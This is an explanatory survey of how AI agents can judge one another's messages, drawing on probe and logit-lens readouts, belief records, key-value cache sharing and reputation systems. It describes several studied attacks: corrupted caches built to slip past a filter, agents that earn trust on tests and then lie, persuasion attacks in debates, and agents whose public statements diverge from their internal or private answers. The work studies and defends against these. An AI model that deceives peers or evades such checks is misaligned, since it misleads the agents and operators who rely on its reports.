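When their earlier answer was visible, agents in three of the four models still represented the premise of the answer they had abandoned. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 on the same cases. When the earlier answer was hidden, agents in all four models represented the premise, so they could work it out again from the question, without rereading their earlier answer, while stating an answer that contradicted it.

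The scores depend on the cut-off. When the premise had to rank in the top 10 instead of the top 100, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.12 and the other models scored 0.00. The lens therefore detects a weak trace, but the trace is still informative because the unrelated entity rarely appears.

Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 in Gemma and 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B. Most of these cases came from questions about birthplaces and universities, where a wrong answer fits many premises. The agents may have associated the peers' answer with a premise without reasoning back to it.

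Ni and Zou also tested whether the original premise could still affect the answer. They strengthened the premise's direction in the activations of agents that had given in, and checked whether the original answer became the most likely one. Strengthening the direction of the original answer did this in 66% to 98% of cases, so the method worked in every model. Strengthening the premise did so in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated premise. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In Gemma the premise had no more effect than an unrelated one, and in Llama it had no effect. Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results, which biases the test towards positive findings.

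They conclude that the agents represented a premise, but do not claim that the agents believed it. An agent may represent a country's name simply because the question calls for it, just as someone persuaded that the answer is Rome might still think of Spain. Only the Qwen models provided any evidence that the premise could help produce an answer, as a belief should.

A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a wrong answer whatever they believed, almost all complied. Their premise scores fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the agents answered alone. Nobody had persuaded these agents of anything, but they may have skipped working out their own answer because they had no use for it. So although finding the premise is evidence of dissent, an operator can't conclude from its absence that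 the agent agrees.

The readouts also did not improve group decisions in general. In unscripted debates, Ni and Zou compared the most common stated answer with the answer that ranked highest in most agents' activations. After the first exchange, the most common stated answer was at least as accurate in every model, for example 76% against 71% in Qwen3.5-4B. The readouts did better only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, where many agents switched, for unclear reasons, to answers that none of their peers had given.

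### Accurate estimates that don't guide play

A readout can also describe the world correctly but mispredict what the agent will do. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared models' activations, statements and actions in games with hidden information. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played a repeated game with two actions, a variant of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player must hide that they don't know a secret word. Before a move, the researchers used a probe to estimate a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card. They separately asked the model to state the same fact.

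The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout. To check that the inference wasn't happening in the probes, the researchers fitted the same type of formula to the history of the game. It did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. For facts that are harder to work out, such as the opponent's type, it did little better than guessing. So the models had inferred these facts internally, even though they often failed to report them.

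These internal estimates got worse when a model had to combine several inferences and as games went on. At first, the estimates changed with new evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10 of the repeated game, the correlation between the actual changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

The models also made poor use of what they represented. In the repeated game, a model would have earned more in about 95% of games by playing the best response to its own probed estimate than it actually did. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34% of the distance from random to optimal play, and acting on its probed estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. One cause was a tendency to choose whichever action was labeled "A".

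Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found brought play closer to the intended behaviour in about 70% of trials of the repeated game, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the probed estimate into the prompt changed the models' actions much more, but didn't consistently raise their earnings. The gap may shrink as models improve. GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not available, mostly acted on its stated beliefs in games with two actions, but less so with three.

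The value of a probe therefore depends on what the observer wants to know. The coding agent may learn more about whether the module works from the reviewer's activations than from the reviewer's message. But the same probe could mislead it about whether the reviewer will approve the next module. If it did, an interpretationist would deny that the probed estimate is the reviewer's belief. Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" in the game theorist's sense, for the estimate that optimal play requires, and accept that philosophers may mean something else.

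### Writing beliefs down

An agent's builder can avoid decoding activations by giving the agent an explicit belief record. A separate program stores the agent's estimates, updates them by a fixed rule and supplies them to the model when it acts. The operator can read the record and could let peers read it too. Chattopadhayay and Halder's module for the Tiger problem works this way, but it needs a list of states in advance.

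Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, designed a record for debates in ordinary language. A language model extracts the arguments from each message. Each argument i gets a direction pᵢ, which is +1 if it supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, and a strength sᵢ between 0 and 1. The engine then computes:

L = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)
S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

The stance S runs from −1 (opposed) to +1 (in favour). The weight γᵢ equals the anchoring a for arguments the agent started with and the uptake u for those it encountered later.

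Suppose a reviewer is judging whether the module is safe and starts with one supporting argument of strength 0.8, that the unit tests pass. With a = 0.7, L is ln(1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44 and S is 0.22. Another agent then points out that no test covers the end of the month, an opposing argument of strength 0.9. With u = 0.4, this argument subtracts ln(1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.31 from L, which leaves L at 0.14 and S at 0.07. With u = 1, it would subtract 0.64 and S would fall to −0.10. An auditor can see which argument moved the stance and by how much.

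If a new argument closely resembles an earlier one on the same side, the engine counts only the stronger of the two. Three peers that repeat the same point therefore affect the record no more than one would, so a majority cannot sway it by repetition alone.

The stance clearly shaped what agents wrote. When a separate model rated their messages without seeing the assigned stance, its ratings correlated with that stance at 0.96. But the engine computes S outside the language model and then instructs the model to express it, so Yang and colleagues make no claim about how the model forms beliefs. A receiver also shouldn't treat S as a calibrated probability, because the strengths rate how good an argument is and don't measure how much more likely the argument would be if the module were safe than if it were unsafe.

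The rule is also only a rough model of human opinion. Yang and colleagues replayed the arguments that 2,495 participants received in online discussions. On the scale from −1 to 1, the engine's typical error in predicting their final opinions was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for assuming nobody had changed their mind.

Li and colleagues propose a richer record. Each entry holds a belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source, and a score for how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. A "cognitive firewall" blocks large changes that exploit a vulnerable belief and lack enough evidence. Agreement among peers counts for less if they share a source or seem to be coordinating. If three agents vouched for a module after reading the same test log, their agreement would count more like one report than three.

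In tests of a prototype on 1,013 cases of deception with text and images, a judge model rated 67.9% of a model's direct responses unsafe, compared with 8.2% with the firewall. The firewall wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 attack cases involving agents with tools, it reduced the selection of malicious tools from 6.5% to zero. These tests measure how well the record filters bad behaviour, not whether its entries match anything in the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an extra belief layer can accumulate its own errors, and that a record of which beliefs are easiest to change would also help a manipulator.

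Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, tested whether agents act on such a record. They ran 1,080 nine-player games of Werewolf in which every player used DeepSeek's chat model. A separate program kept each agent's probabilities for the other players' roles. After a public claim, for example, the program changed the log-odds by the product of the weight for that type of evidence, the direction the evidence pointed, and the speaker's credibility.

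The side without werewolves won 39% of 200 games when agents could see their records, and 20.5% of 200 matched games when the records were hidden. But an agent's action matched the record's top suspect only about 21% of the time. Agents could have used the record in other ways, such as ruling players out, so this figure understates its influence.

Other results make it unlikely that agents simply reasoned better with a record to consult. Showing the records only to the werewolves raised their opponents' win rate to 31.3%, while showing them only to the opponents raised it to just 25.3%. A prompt that pressed agents harder to follow the record increased the match between their decisions and the record from 25% to 28% and didn't improve results. Gao and colleagues do not settle what caused the improvement. They recommend using the record as a baseline for audits, so that a reviewer can find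 the decisions where an agent departed from it.

For the coding agent, a belief record is another output. A reviewer whose record gives the module a 60% chance of being sound can still write "safe to deploy", and a dishonest operator could keep one record for itself and publish another. The record's advantage is that it lists evidence, so the coding agent can check whether a cited test log exists even if it can't check the 60%.

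### Passing internal state in place of text

Agents can also share their internal state without anyone decoding it. As a language model reads, it saves intermediate results for every token in a store called the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. If two agents run on the same model architecture, one can send this cache to the other, which continues as if it had processed the text itself. *KVMARK* (2026) describes how this handoff preserves information that a text message would lose.

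In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) gave several specialist agents different pieces of the evidence needed to answer a question. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short visible statement and its full cache. With Qwen3-4B, the coordinator answered 33.8% of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 23.1% when the specialists sent only text. This difference could be due to chance, but on 7,405 questions from another benchmark the figures were 45.0% and 24.4%. The caches averaged 279 megabytes per question in the smaller test.

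The cache also let a malicious specialist do harm that a reader of the messages couldn't see. When Brito and Baquero replaced part of one specialist's cache with random numbers, the coordinator's accuracy fell from 32.3% to zero, even though the specialist's visible statement could still look plausible. A filter for unusually large values caught crude attacks of this kind. But the researchers also designed an attack, with access to the coordinator's weights, that kept the values within the normal range. The filter missed it, and accuracy fell to 7.7%.

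Brito and Baquero then attached an authentication code that tied each cache to its sender, the session and the visible statement. The coordinator accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 that had been altered in transit. The code doesn't protect against a dishonest sender, because a malicious specialist can authenticate a corrupted cache as easily as an honest one.

The coordinator computes with the cache but can't read it, so it can't check whether the cache agrees with the visible statement. A coding agent that accepted the reviewer's cache would let the reviewer directly influence its processing. If the agent is unsure whether to trust a sentence from the reviewer, it has even less reason to accept 279 megabytes that nobody can interpret.

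### What a stranger could use

Researchers tested probes and lenses on models they ran themselves. A2A doesn't require the reviewer to share its internal state, and the reviewer's operator has reasons not to, since activations and logs could expose the reviewer's instructions and other customers' data. If the operator uses a closed model through an API, it doesn't have the activations to share.

Even with access to a model's internals, an observer can't reuse a readout made for another model. A probe needs labelled cases from the model it will read and for the fact it will estimate. Ni and Zou read layers 17 to 23 of 32 in Llama but layers 52 to 55 of 64 in the larger Qwen model. For Gemma, they fitted a new lens because the existing one came from a version without instruction training. The old lens gave a premise score of 0.11, and the new one gave 0.24. A coding agent couldn't keep its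 readout matched to a reviewer's model if it didn't know which model that was, or if its operator replaced the model every few months.

The reviewer's operator could run the readout and send the coding agent the result. But a message like "our probe puts the module at 0.93" comes from a party with a stake in the answer, so it raises the same questions as "safe to deploy". If the reviewer runs on an open-weight model, the coding agent's operator could probe its own copy instead, though this has the same limits as asking a copy for a probability.

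An independent auditor with access to the reviewer could plant failing tests, check whether the reviewer's activations represent the fault when its message omits it, and publish how often this happens. The coding agent would then know how this version of the reviewer generally behaves, but not whether a particular message is an exception. The audit would lose its value as soon as the operator changed the model or its instructions, and the coding agent might be unable to detect the change.

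## The case for trusting a sender by its track record

A coding agent can rely on a reviewer's message "safe to deploy" without knowing what the reviewer believes, if it knows how often such messages from that reviewer are correct. In Amgoud and Demolombe's terms, it then trusts the message's validity and doesn't have to judge the reviewer's sincerity and competence separately. Supporters of the track-record view would therefore focus on keeping a log of past claims and outcomes, which requires no access to the reviewer's activations and no theory of its motives.

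### Trusting a stranger

In an open system, an agent's first message often comes from a stranger with no track record. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer may believe a stranger. David Hume argued in 1748 that people rely on witnesses only because experience has taught them that testimony usually matches the facts. Elizabeth Fricker defends a narrower version. She holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think this particular speaker is sincere and competent on the subject, and should watch for signs of the opposite.

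C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge hold that speakers deserve trust by default. Coady objects that nobody could do the checking Hume's account requires. People have checked very few reports first-hand, and most of what they count as confirmation came from other people. Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend to present truths. A hearer may therefore accept what it is told unless it has stronger reasons not to.

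Burge's argument is weaker for language models, which write intelligible text whether or not it is true. Even on his account, a reviewer's stake in the answer could be a reason for doubt. Coady's objection is harder to avoid because a coding agent that looks up a reviewer's ratings is trusting the agents that supplied them. The track-record view is closest to Hume's, and its supporters can reply that a program can log every claim it receives and check far more of them than a person could. For such a program, the dispute is partly about what trust score to give a sender with no track record.

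### Counting claims that proved correct

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way to turn feedback on online traders into a rating. Applied to the reviewer, the method assumes that each of its claims has the same unknown chance of being right, and that at first every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule then updates this distribution after each outcome. If r claims have proved right and s wrong, the result is a beta distribution, whose average is:

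P(next claim is right) = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

If 8 of a sender's 10 claims were borne out, its estimated reliability is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75. This is lower than the raw success rate of 80% because ten claims are limited evidence. A sender with no track record gets 1/2, and one that has never been wrong needs 98 confirmed claims to reach 0.99.

The same counts can also show how much evidence supports the rating. Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, divides the receiver's opinion into belief that the claim is right, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to one:

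belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives the rating.

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 right, 2 wrong | 8/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 0.75 |
| 50 right, 50 wrong | 50/102 | 50/102 | 2/102 | 0.50 |

The coding agent should treat the two senders differently, even though both are rated 0.50. One correct claim would raise the newcomer's rating to 0.67, but it would raise the rating of the reviewer with 100 past claims only to 0.505. The agent should therefore give the newcomer a small task whose result it can check. It would learn almost nothing from testing the experienced reviewer again, so it should inspect the module directly or find out which kinds of claim that reviewer gets wrong.

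The coding agent can also use another agent's record of the reviewer, weighted by how much it trusts that agent. Suppose a third agent reports the 8 and 2, and the coding agent's belief in its advice is 0.5. In Jøsang and Ismail's method, the coding agent halves the reported belief and disbelief and assigns the rest to uncertainty. The rating falls from 0.75 to 0.63. If the coding agent completely distrusted the third agent, the rating would be 0.50, the same as with no report. This partly answers Coady, though the coding agent still needs some basis for its trust in the third agent.

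A high rating doesn't prove that a reviewer's messages are informative. If 90% of modules are sound, a reviewer that writes "safe" about every module will be right 90% of the time, but the coding agent will learn nothing from its messages. The coding agent should compare the rating with the share of modules that are sound, and keep a separate count for the reviewer's "not safe" messages.

### Learning whom to believe from five earlier questions

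Language-model agents often judge a peer by its current message alone. This fails when the receiver doesn't know enough to check the content, because a confident made-up answer can look better than a short correct one. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four peers answer a question about which property of a sound stays the same when it enters a denser medium. All four argued fluently, but three were wrong, including one that called its answer "the obvious, undeniable truth".

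Before each question, the researchers also showed the model five earlier questions and each peer's answers to them, but no answer key. The model had to use its own knowledge to work out who had been right. This can help because a model that can't answer the present question may still be able to answer several of the earlier ones.

Giving the models their peers' history was not enough to make them rely on it. In a first experiment, two models with about 3 billion parameters were each given two peers, one always right and one always wrong. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They then swapped the peers' roles in the test question only, so that the peer with the perfect history was wrong. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse. When peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems fell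 only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it was mostly judging the current answers. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the history. It describes how reliable each peer has been or, in the stricter version, names the most trustworthy one.
2. The model sees its own conclusion from the first stage, the new question and the peers' new answers. It no longer sees the history itself.

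In the stricter version, training rewards the model for naming the reliable peer in the first stage and for answering correctly in the second. When Zhou and colleagues instead gave both rewards to a model that saw everything at once, it learned to pick out the reliable peer from clues in the current answers, and its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2% when peers gave only answers.

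The main experiment had four peers. In the adversarial version, all four ran on the same model. One always defended the correct answer, and the other three argued for wrong answers using reasoning with small errors. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions when peers showed their reasoning. Zhou and colleagues trained the two smallest models and only prompted the others.

| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With history, in two stages |
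|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

With the history, every model answered five or ten more questions correctly than it did with peers alone. The 4-billion-parameter model also beat the 30-billion-parameter model that had no history. On 40 harder science questions where peers gave only their answers, Gemini 3 Pro got all 40 right. Qwen 3-8B got only half right, slightly fewer than it did alone. It had named the reliable peer only 40% of the time (guessing would give 25%), probably because it could answer too few of the earlier questions itself.

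Gains were smaller when the peers were four different models that all tried to be right. The best peer was Gemini 3 Flash, which gave Gemini 3 Pro little new information. A sender's good record is therefore most useful when the receiver doesn't already have the sender's information.

The adversarial test was also easier than most real cases because its peers were either always right or always wrong. After five rounds, the beta formula would rate them 0.86 and 0.14. If one reviewer were instead right 90% of the time and another 80%, the better reviewer would have the higher rating only about half the time after five claims each, even if the coding agent knew which claims were correct.

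Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap test on the new method, and this time the models did rely on the record. Models that learn to do this become vulnerable when a trusted peer starts giving wrong answers. On the general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 98.9% to 65.6% after the swap, while GPT-5-mini's fell less, from 90.0% to 83.3%. On the science questions with answers only, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5% to 35.0%, far below the 90% it scored with no peers.

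### Trust that agents report and trust that they act on

An operator may want to know how much its coding agent trusts a reviewer. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared three ways to measure this in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3:

- a psychological questionnaire with 18 questions, such as whether the partner behaves consistently;
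- investment games, in which the model decides how much of a budget of up to $100,000 to entrust to its partner;
- persuasion, measured by whether the model changes its answer after the partner argues against it.

The researchers tried 24 ways of building trust, including small talk, scripted conversations and instructions that described a long collaboration. If the three methods measured the same thing, whatever raised one score should have raised the others. The two persuasion tests were closely correlated (0.88), but the "faith" part of the questionnaire had a correlation of −0.54 with investment at medium stakes, and most correlations between different types of measure were close to zero or negative. With only 24 data points, many of the weaker correlations could be due to chance. Even so, an operator has no reason from these results to think that an agent's stated trust predicts what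 it will do.

Trust also grew without any evidence of reliability. Buyl and colleagues kept the argument the same across their persuasion tests, yet models changed their answers to contentious yes-or-no questions 15.5 to 18.1 percentage points more often after a few turns of small talk, depending on its style. A friendly reviewer could gain influence over a coding agent this way before any of its claims had been checked. An operator can guard against this by using a separate program to compute the rating from outcomes alone.

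The agent must then use the rating. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate over a series of projects. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the agents rated one another, and only these ratings carried over to the next game. In one version, each agent counted the others' cooperative and uncooperative acts, and a program applied the beta formula to the counts, giving less weight to older games.

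The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, and the beta method did so reliably in every condition, but the ratings alone didn't significantly improve the outcomes. Agreement rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the agents also received guidance on how to use the ratings. A coding agent that rates its reviewers therefore also needs a rule for using the ratings, such as running its own tests whenever a reviewer's rating for this kind of claim is below 0.9.

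### Claims that nobody checks

A track record can include only claims that someone later confirms or refutes. As with scoring rules, the coding agent can't grade warnings about modules it never releases. If it counts a released module as sound after a week, it will credit the reviewer for calling modules sound that fail at the end of the month.

One way to fill the gap is to grade claims by whether other agents agree with them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, bases part of an agent's standing on its agreement with other reviewers, weighted by the quality of the outcome. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) apply subjective logic to debates between language models, using the similarity of the agents' answers and reasoning as evidence. They point out that, without the true answer, nobody can establish during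 a debate whether an agent's reasoning is correct. Their "belief" therefore measures how far one agent leans towards another, which is useful for managing a debate but is not a track record. As in peer prediction, reviewers that share a mistake can still score well.

Supporters of the track-record view have better remedies. The coding agent can ask for narrow claims that it can check, as supporters of the commitment view also recommend. It can also mix in tasks whose answers it knows, such as modules with planted faults. A reviewer that can't tell these from real work has to treat both with care. These tests take time and money, and a reviewer may behave differently if it recognises them.

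### Trust earned in order to spend it

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, used known answers to protect groups of agents from an attacker. The agents answered multiple-choice questions and discussed them for ten rounds. One agent, the attacker, had instructions to defend a wrong answer throughout. On questions the group got right without an attacker, the researchers measured how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one.

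As a defence, the owner of the system first gave every agent ten test questions and squared its accuracy to get a trust weight. An agent that was right 80% of the time got 0.64. The owner then attached the sender's weight to each message and instructed receivers to add up the weights behind each option instead of counting votes. The agents could not change the weights.

This worked for all five models against an attacker that always lied. The researchers then tried an attacker that answered the test questions correctly and started lying afterwards. They also tested a version in which the owner kept updating the weights, using a random 20% of the later questions. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

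| Model | No weights, attacker always lies | Fixed weights, attacker always lies | Fixed weights, attacker passes the test first | Updated weights, attacker passes the test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

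An attacker that passed the test did much more damage than it could have in a group without trust weights. Ten correct answers gave it a weight of 1, which could exceed the weight of an honest agent that had made mistakes, and the receivers had instructions to follow it. Continuing to update the weights removed most of this advantage, but for three of the five models the attack still succeeded more often than without weights. Abedini and colleagues note that this was a worst case, because the attacker knew which questions were tests.

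Random updates work because the attacker lies repeatedly. If the owner checks each claim with 20% probability, an agent that lies ten times has only an 11% chance of escaping every check. An agent that lies once has an 80% chance of escaping. A check after the release comes too late to prevent the harm. A reviewer could be honest about 50 minor modules and then lie about the one that handles payments. Jøsang and Ismail describe a similar case on eBay, where three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built up through honest sales and by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

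Their system can weight feedback by the value of the transaction. If each of the 50 minor modules counts as a tenth of a claim, the reviewer's rating falls from 0.98 to 0.86 and its uncertainty rises from 0.04 to 0.29. The coding agent can also raise the stakes gradually, so that no single claim is worth much more than those already on record, but this can't remove the risk, because every increase relies on claims about less valuable modules.

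### New names and copied agents

A reviewer with a bad record can return under a new name. If it got 2 claims right and 8 wrong, its rating would be 0.25, and a new identity would raise it to 0.50. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. An agent's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), and both attract business. At each point, the agent can continue honestly, or cheat once for a gain and start again from a worse position.

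Suppose a reviewer with a good record earns $1,000 a month more than a newcomer, and rebuilding that record under a new identity would take five months. The new identity costs $100, so starting over would cost the reviewer about $5,100. If a single false "safe" is worth $8,000 to the reviewer, it gains by lying. A good record is supposed to deter lying, but it also attracts larger jobs, which can increase the possible gain from a lie.

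Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the example, a $4,000 deposit would raise the loss to $9,100 and make the lie unprofitable. But deposits make honest work more expensive and can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into quality. Someone also has to establish that the agent cheated, which again requires a claim that others can check.

Another remedy is to trust newcomers less. The 0.50 comes from counting half of the uncertainty in the newcomer's favour. If only 20% of newcomers' claims in this system have proved right, the coding agent can count a fifth of the uncertainty instead and start them at 0.20. A reviewer rated 0.25 would then gain nothing from a new name. *Deliberative Curation* limits newcomers to low-stakes topics until they have earned the right to review. Such rules also burden honest newcomers, and *AgentReputation* (2026),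 a proposed framework for agents that write and audit software, lists how to start a record as an open challenge.

Software also makes identities easy to copy. An operator can run a hundred copies of a well-rated reviewer, and the original's record is good evidence about all of them if they share its model, instructions and tools. But the operator could also put a cheaper agent behind the trusted name. A cryptographic signature shows who controls the name, but not which program wrote the message. The coding agent could attach the record to the company behind the reviewer, since a company can't disappear as easily as an agent can. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), open networks still lack a systematic way to link an agent's code, the user responsible for it and someone who can be held accountable.

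### New versions and new subjects

Like an audit, a record can go out of date when the operator changes the reviewer's model or instructions. Jøsang and Ismail handle changes in behaviour by gradually giving old feedback less weight. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies the earlier totals by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.8, eight correct claims followed by two wrong ones give a rating of 0.57. If the two wrong claims came first, the rating is 0.80. Without the factor, the rating is 0.75 in either order.

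Gradual forgetting responds to a new version only after that version has made mistakes. If the operator announces the change, the coding agent can discount the record immediately. Suppose the old version was right 80 times and wrong 20 times, and the coding agent keeps a quarter of each count. The rating only falls from 0.79 to 0.78, but the uncertainty rises from 0.02 to 0.07, so new outcomes change the rating more. Five wrong claims in a row would lower it to 0.66, compared with 0.76 if the coding agent had kept the full record. If the operator doesn't announce the change, the coding agent can repeat a few earlier test tasks at random intervals and look for a drop in accuracy.

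Reliability can also differ between subjects. *MiniRep* (2026), which uses reputation to combine answers in debates between agents, notes that the reliability of language-model agents depends heavily on the task because their work is so varied. Suppose a reviewer has been right about all 30 memory leaks it assessed but only 6 of 10 payment modules. Its overall rating is 0.88, but its rating for payments is 0.58. A coding agent that used the overall rating would trust the reviewer too much on payment modules.

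Keeping a separate record for each subject solves this problem but leaves less evidence in each record. The uncertainty about the reviewer's accuracy is 0.05 over all 40 claims and 0.17 for payments alone. The coding agent can also use evidence from related subjects, for example by counting a correct claim about refunds as half a correct claim about payments. It then has to judge how similar the two subjects are, and it can test that judgement only by checking more claims about payments.

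## How far public messages depart from private answers

When a coding agent accepts a reviewer's message "safe to deploy", it assumes the reviewer believes it. Researchers can test part of this assumption by asking an agent the same question twice, once in front of its peers and once in private. The two answers often differ, and either one can show more agreement with the group. Suppose three agents review a payment module and two of them call it safe. The third may agree in the discussion but tell its operator in private that it expects a fault. It may also stop doubting the module without telling the group.

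### Compliance and acceptance

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, in which people go along with a group, from private acceptance, in which they come to agree with it. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all named the same wrong line. Participants gave the wrong answer about a third of the time, but far less often when they wrote their answers privately, which means that much of their agreement was compliance.

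Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard proposed in 1955 that groups influence people in two ways. Under normative influence, people conform to win approval or avoid conflict, which mainly produces compliance, or public agreement without private belief. Under informational influence, they treat other people's answers as evidence, which can produce acceptance, or private agreement. The economist Timur Kuran later used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. Serge Moscovici argued that a persistent minority, unlike a majority, changes private judgements more than public behaviour.

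Language models can also answer differently when others will see their answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told each of six models that it was attending a 20-person meeting to choose whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave the model a preference, told it that the people it had consulted preferred the other fruit, and added one sentence stating whether the ballot was named or secret. Four of the six models voted with their peers more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot alone, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform in any version.

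Five of the models also conformed more under informational influence, when the prompt said that their peers had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting. Conformity also depends on the type of task. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports that when a model's own information and the group's exactly cancelled out, models gave more weight to the group's information only in a legal task, the most uncertain of three.

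The difference between named and secret votes measures how much an audience changes the model's vote. It doesn't show that the secret vote is what the model believes, especially since the model's preference came from the prompt.

### A false claim that agents accepted but seldom endorsed

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examined how a false claim spreads through a group. Ten agents, all running on the same model, discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In each conversation, zero, one or three of them were attackers, instructed to argue confidently and politely for the same false answer without inventing sources. The other agents each had a name, a profession and an instruction to speak naturally. Nobody warned them about the attackers or asked them to check facts.

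Each agent spoke once per round, in random order, and could see the previous five rounds. After every round, the researchers asked each ordinary agent the question in a separate call and hid the reply from its peers. Another model, the judge, then labelled these private answers and the public messages.

The researchers tested six models on 143 questions from three datasets. One question was who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, and the attackers argued for Muriel Spark instead of the correct answer, John Wyndham. The researchers kept only questions to which a model rarely gave the false answer without discussion, so that they could attribute that answer to the attack if it appeared later.

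Without an attacker, 0.6% of ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after the last round. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. Being in a larger group offered little protection. In a separate test, a single ordinary agent facing one attacker ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for agents in groups of ten on the same questions. This difference could be due to chance.

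Ordinary agents gave the false answer in private much more often than they endorsed it in public. With three attackers, they gave it privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%, counting turns after at least one attacker had spoken. The table breaks down what agents said publicly by their private answer.

| Public message | Private answer false | Private answer true |
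|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the false claim | 34.3% | 2.3% |
| Hedged, ignored the claim or was unrelated to it | 58.3% | 35.8% |
| Rejected the false claim | 7.4% | 61.9% |

In one conversation, the attackers said that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, though he was born in Amsterdam. An agent called Grace privately answered Orchies both before and after the second round, but in that round's discussion it only asked why so many participants had come across Amsterdam.

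About nine in ten endorsements of the claim came with a false private answer, so an endorsement was a good sign that the agent had accepted the claim. About one in nine rejections also came with a false private answer, assuming that nearly all the private answers that weren't false were true. When a message neither endorsed nor rejected the claim, the private answer was false about 63% of the time, compared with 51.6% for all messages, so such a message was weak evidence of acceptance.

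Most of these agents were not lying, since a message that hedges or ignores a claim does not commit the sender to a view. Some of those that rejected the claim changed their minds only after speaking. An agent that agrees with three earlier speakers may also have less reason to repeat their point than a dissenter has to correct it. This could explain why agents with the true answer stated their answer more often than agents with the false one did, even if none were hiding their views.

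Agents' public messages were associated with their later private answers. The clearest evidence comes from agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round. Of those that corrected the false claim, 1.8% gave the false answer in private after the round, compared with 27.8% of those that endorsed it. Endorsing a claim may make an agent more likely to accept it, or agents that are already wavering may be more likely to endorse it. Huang and colleagues note that only a controlled intervention could settle this.

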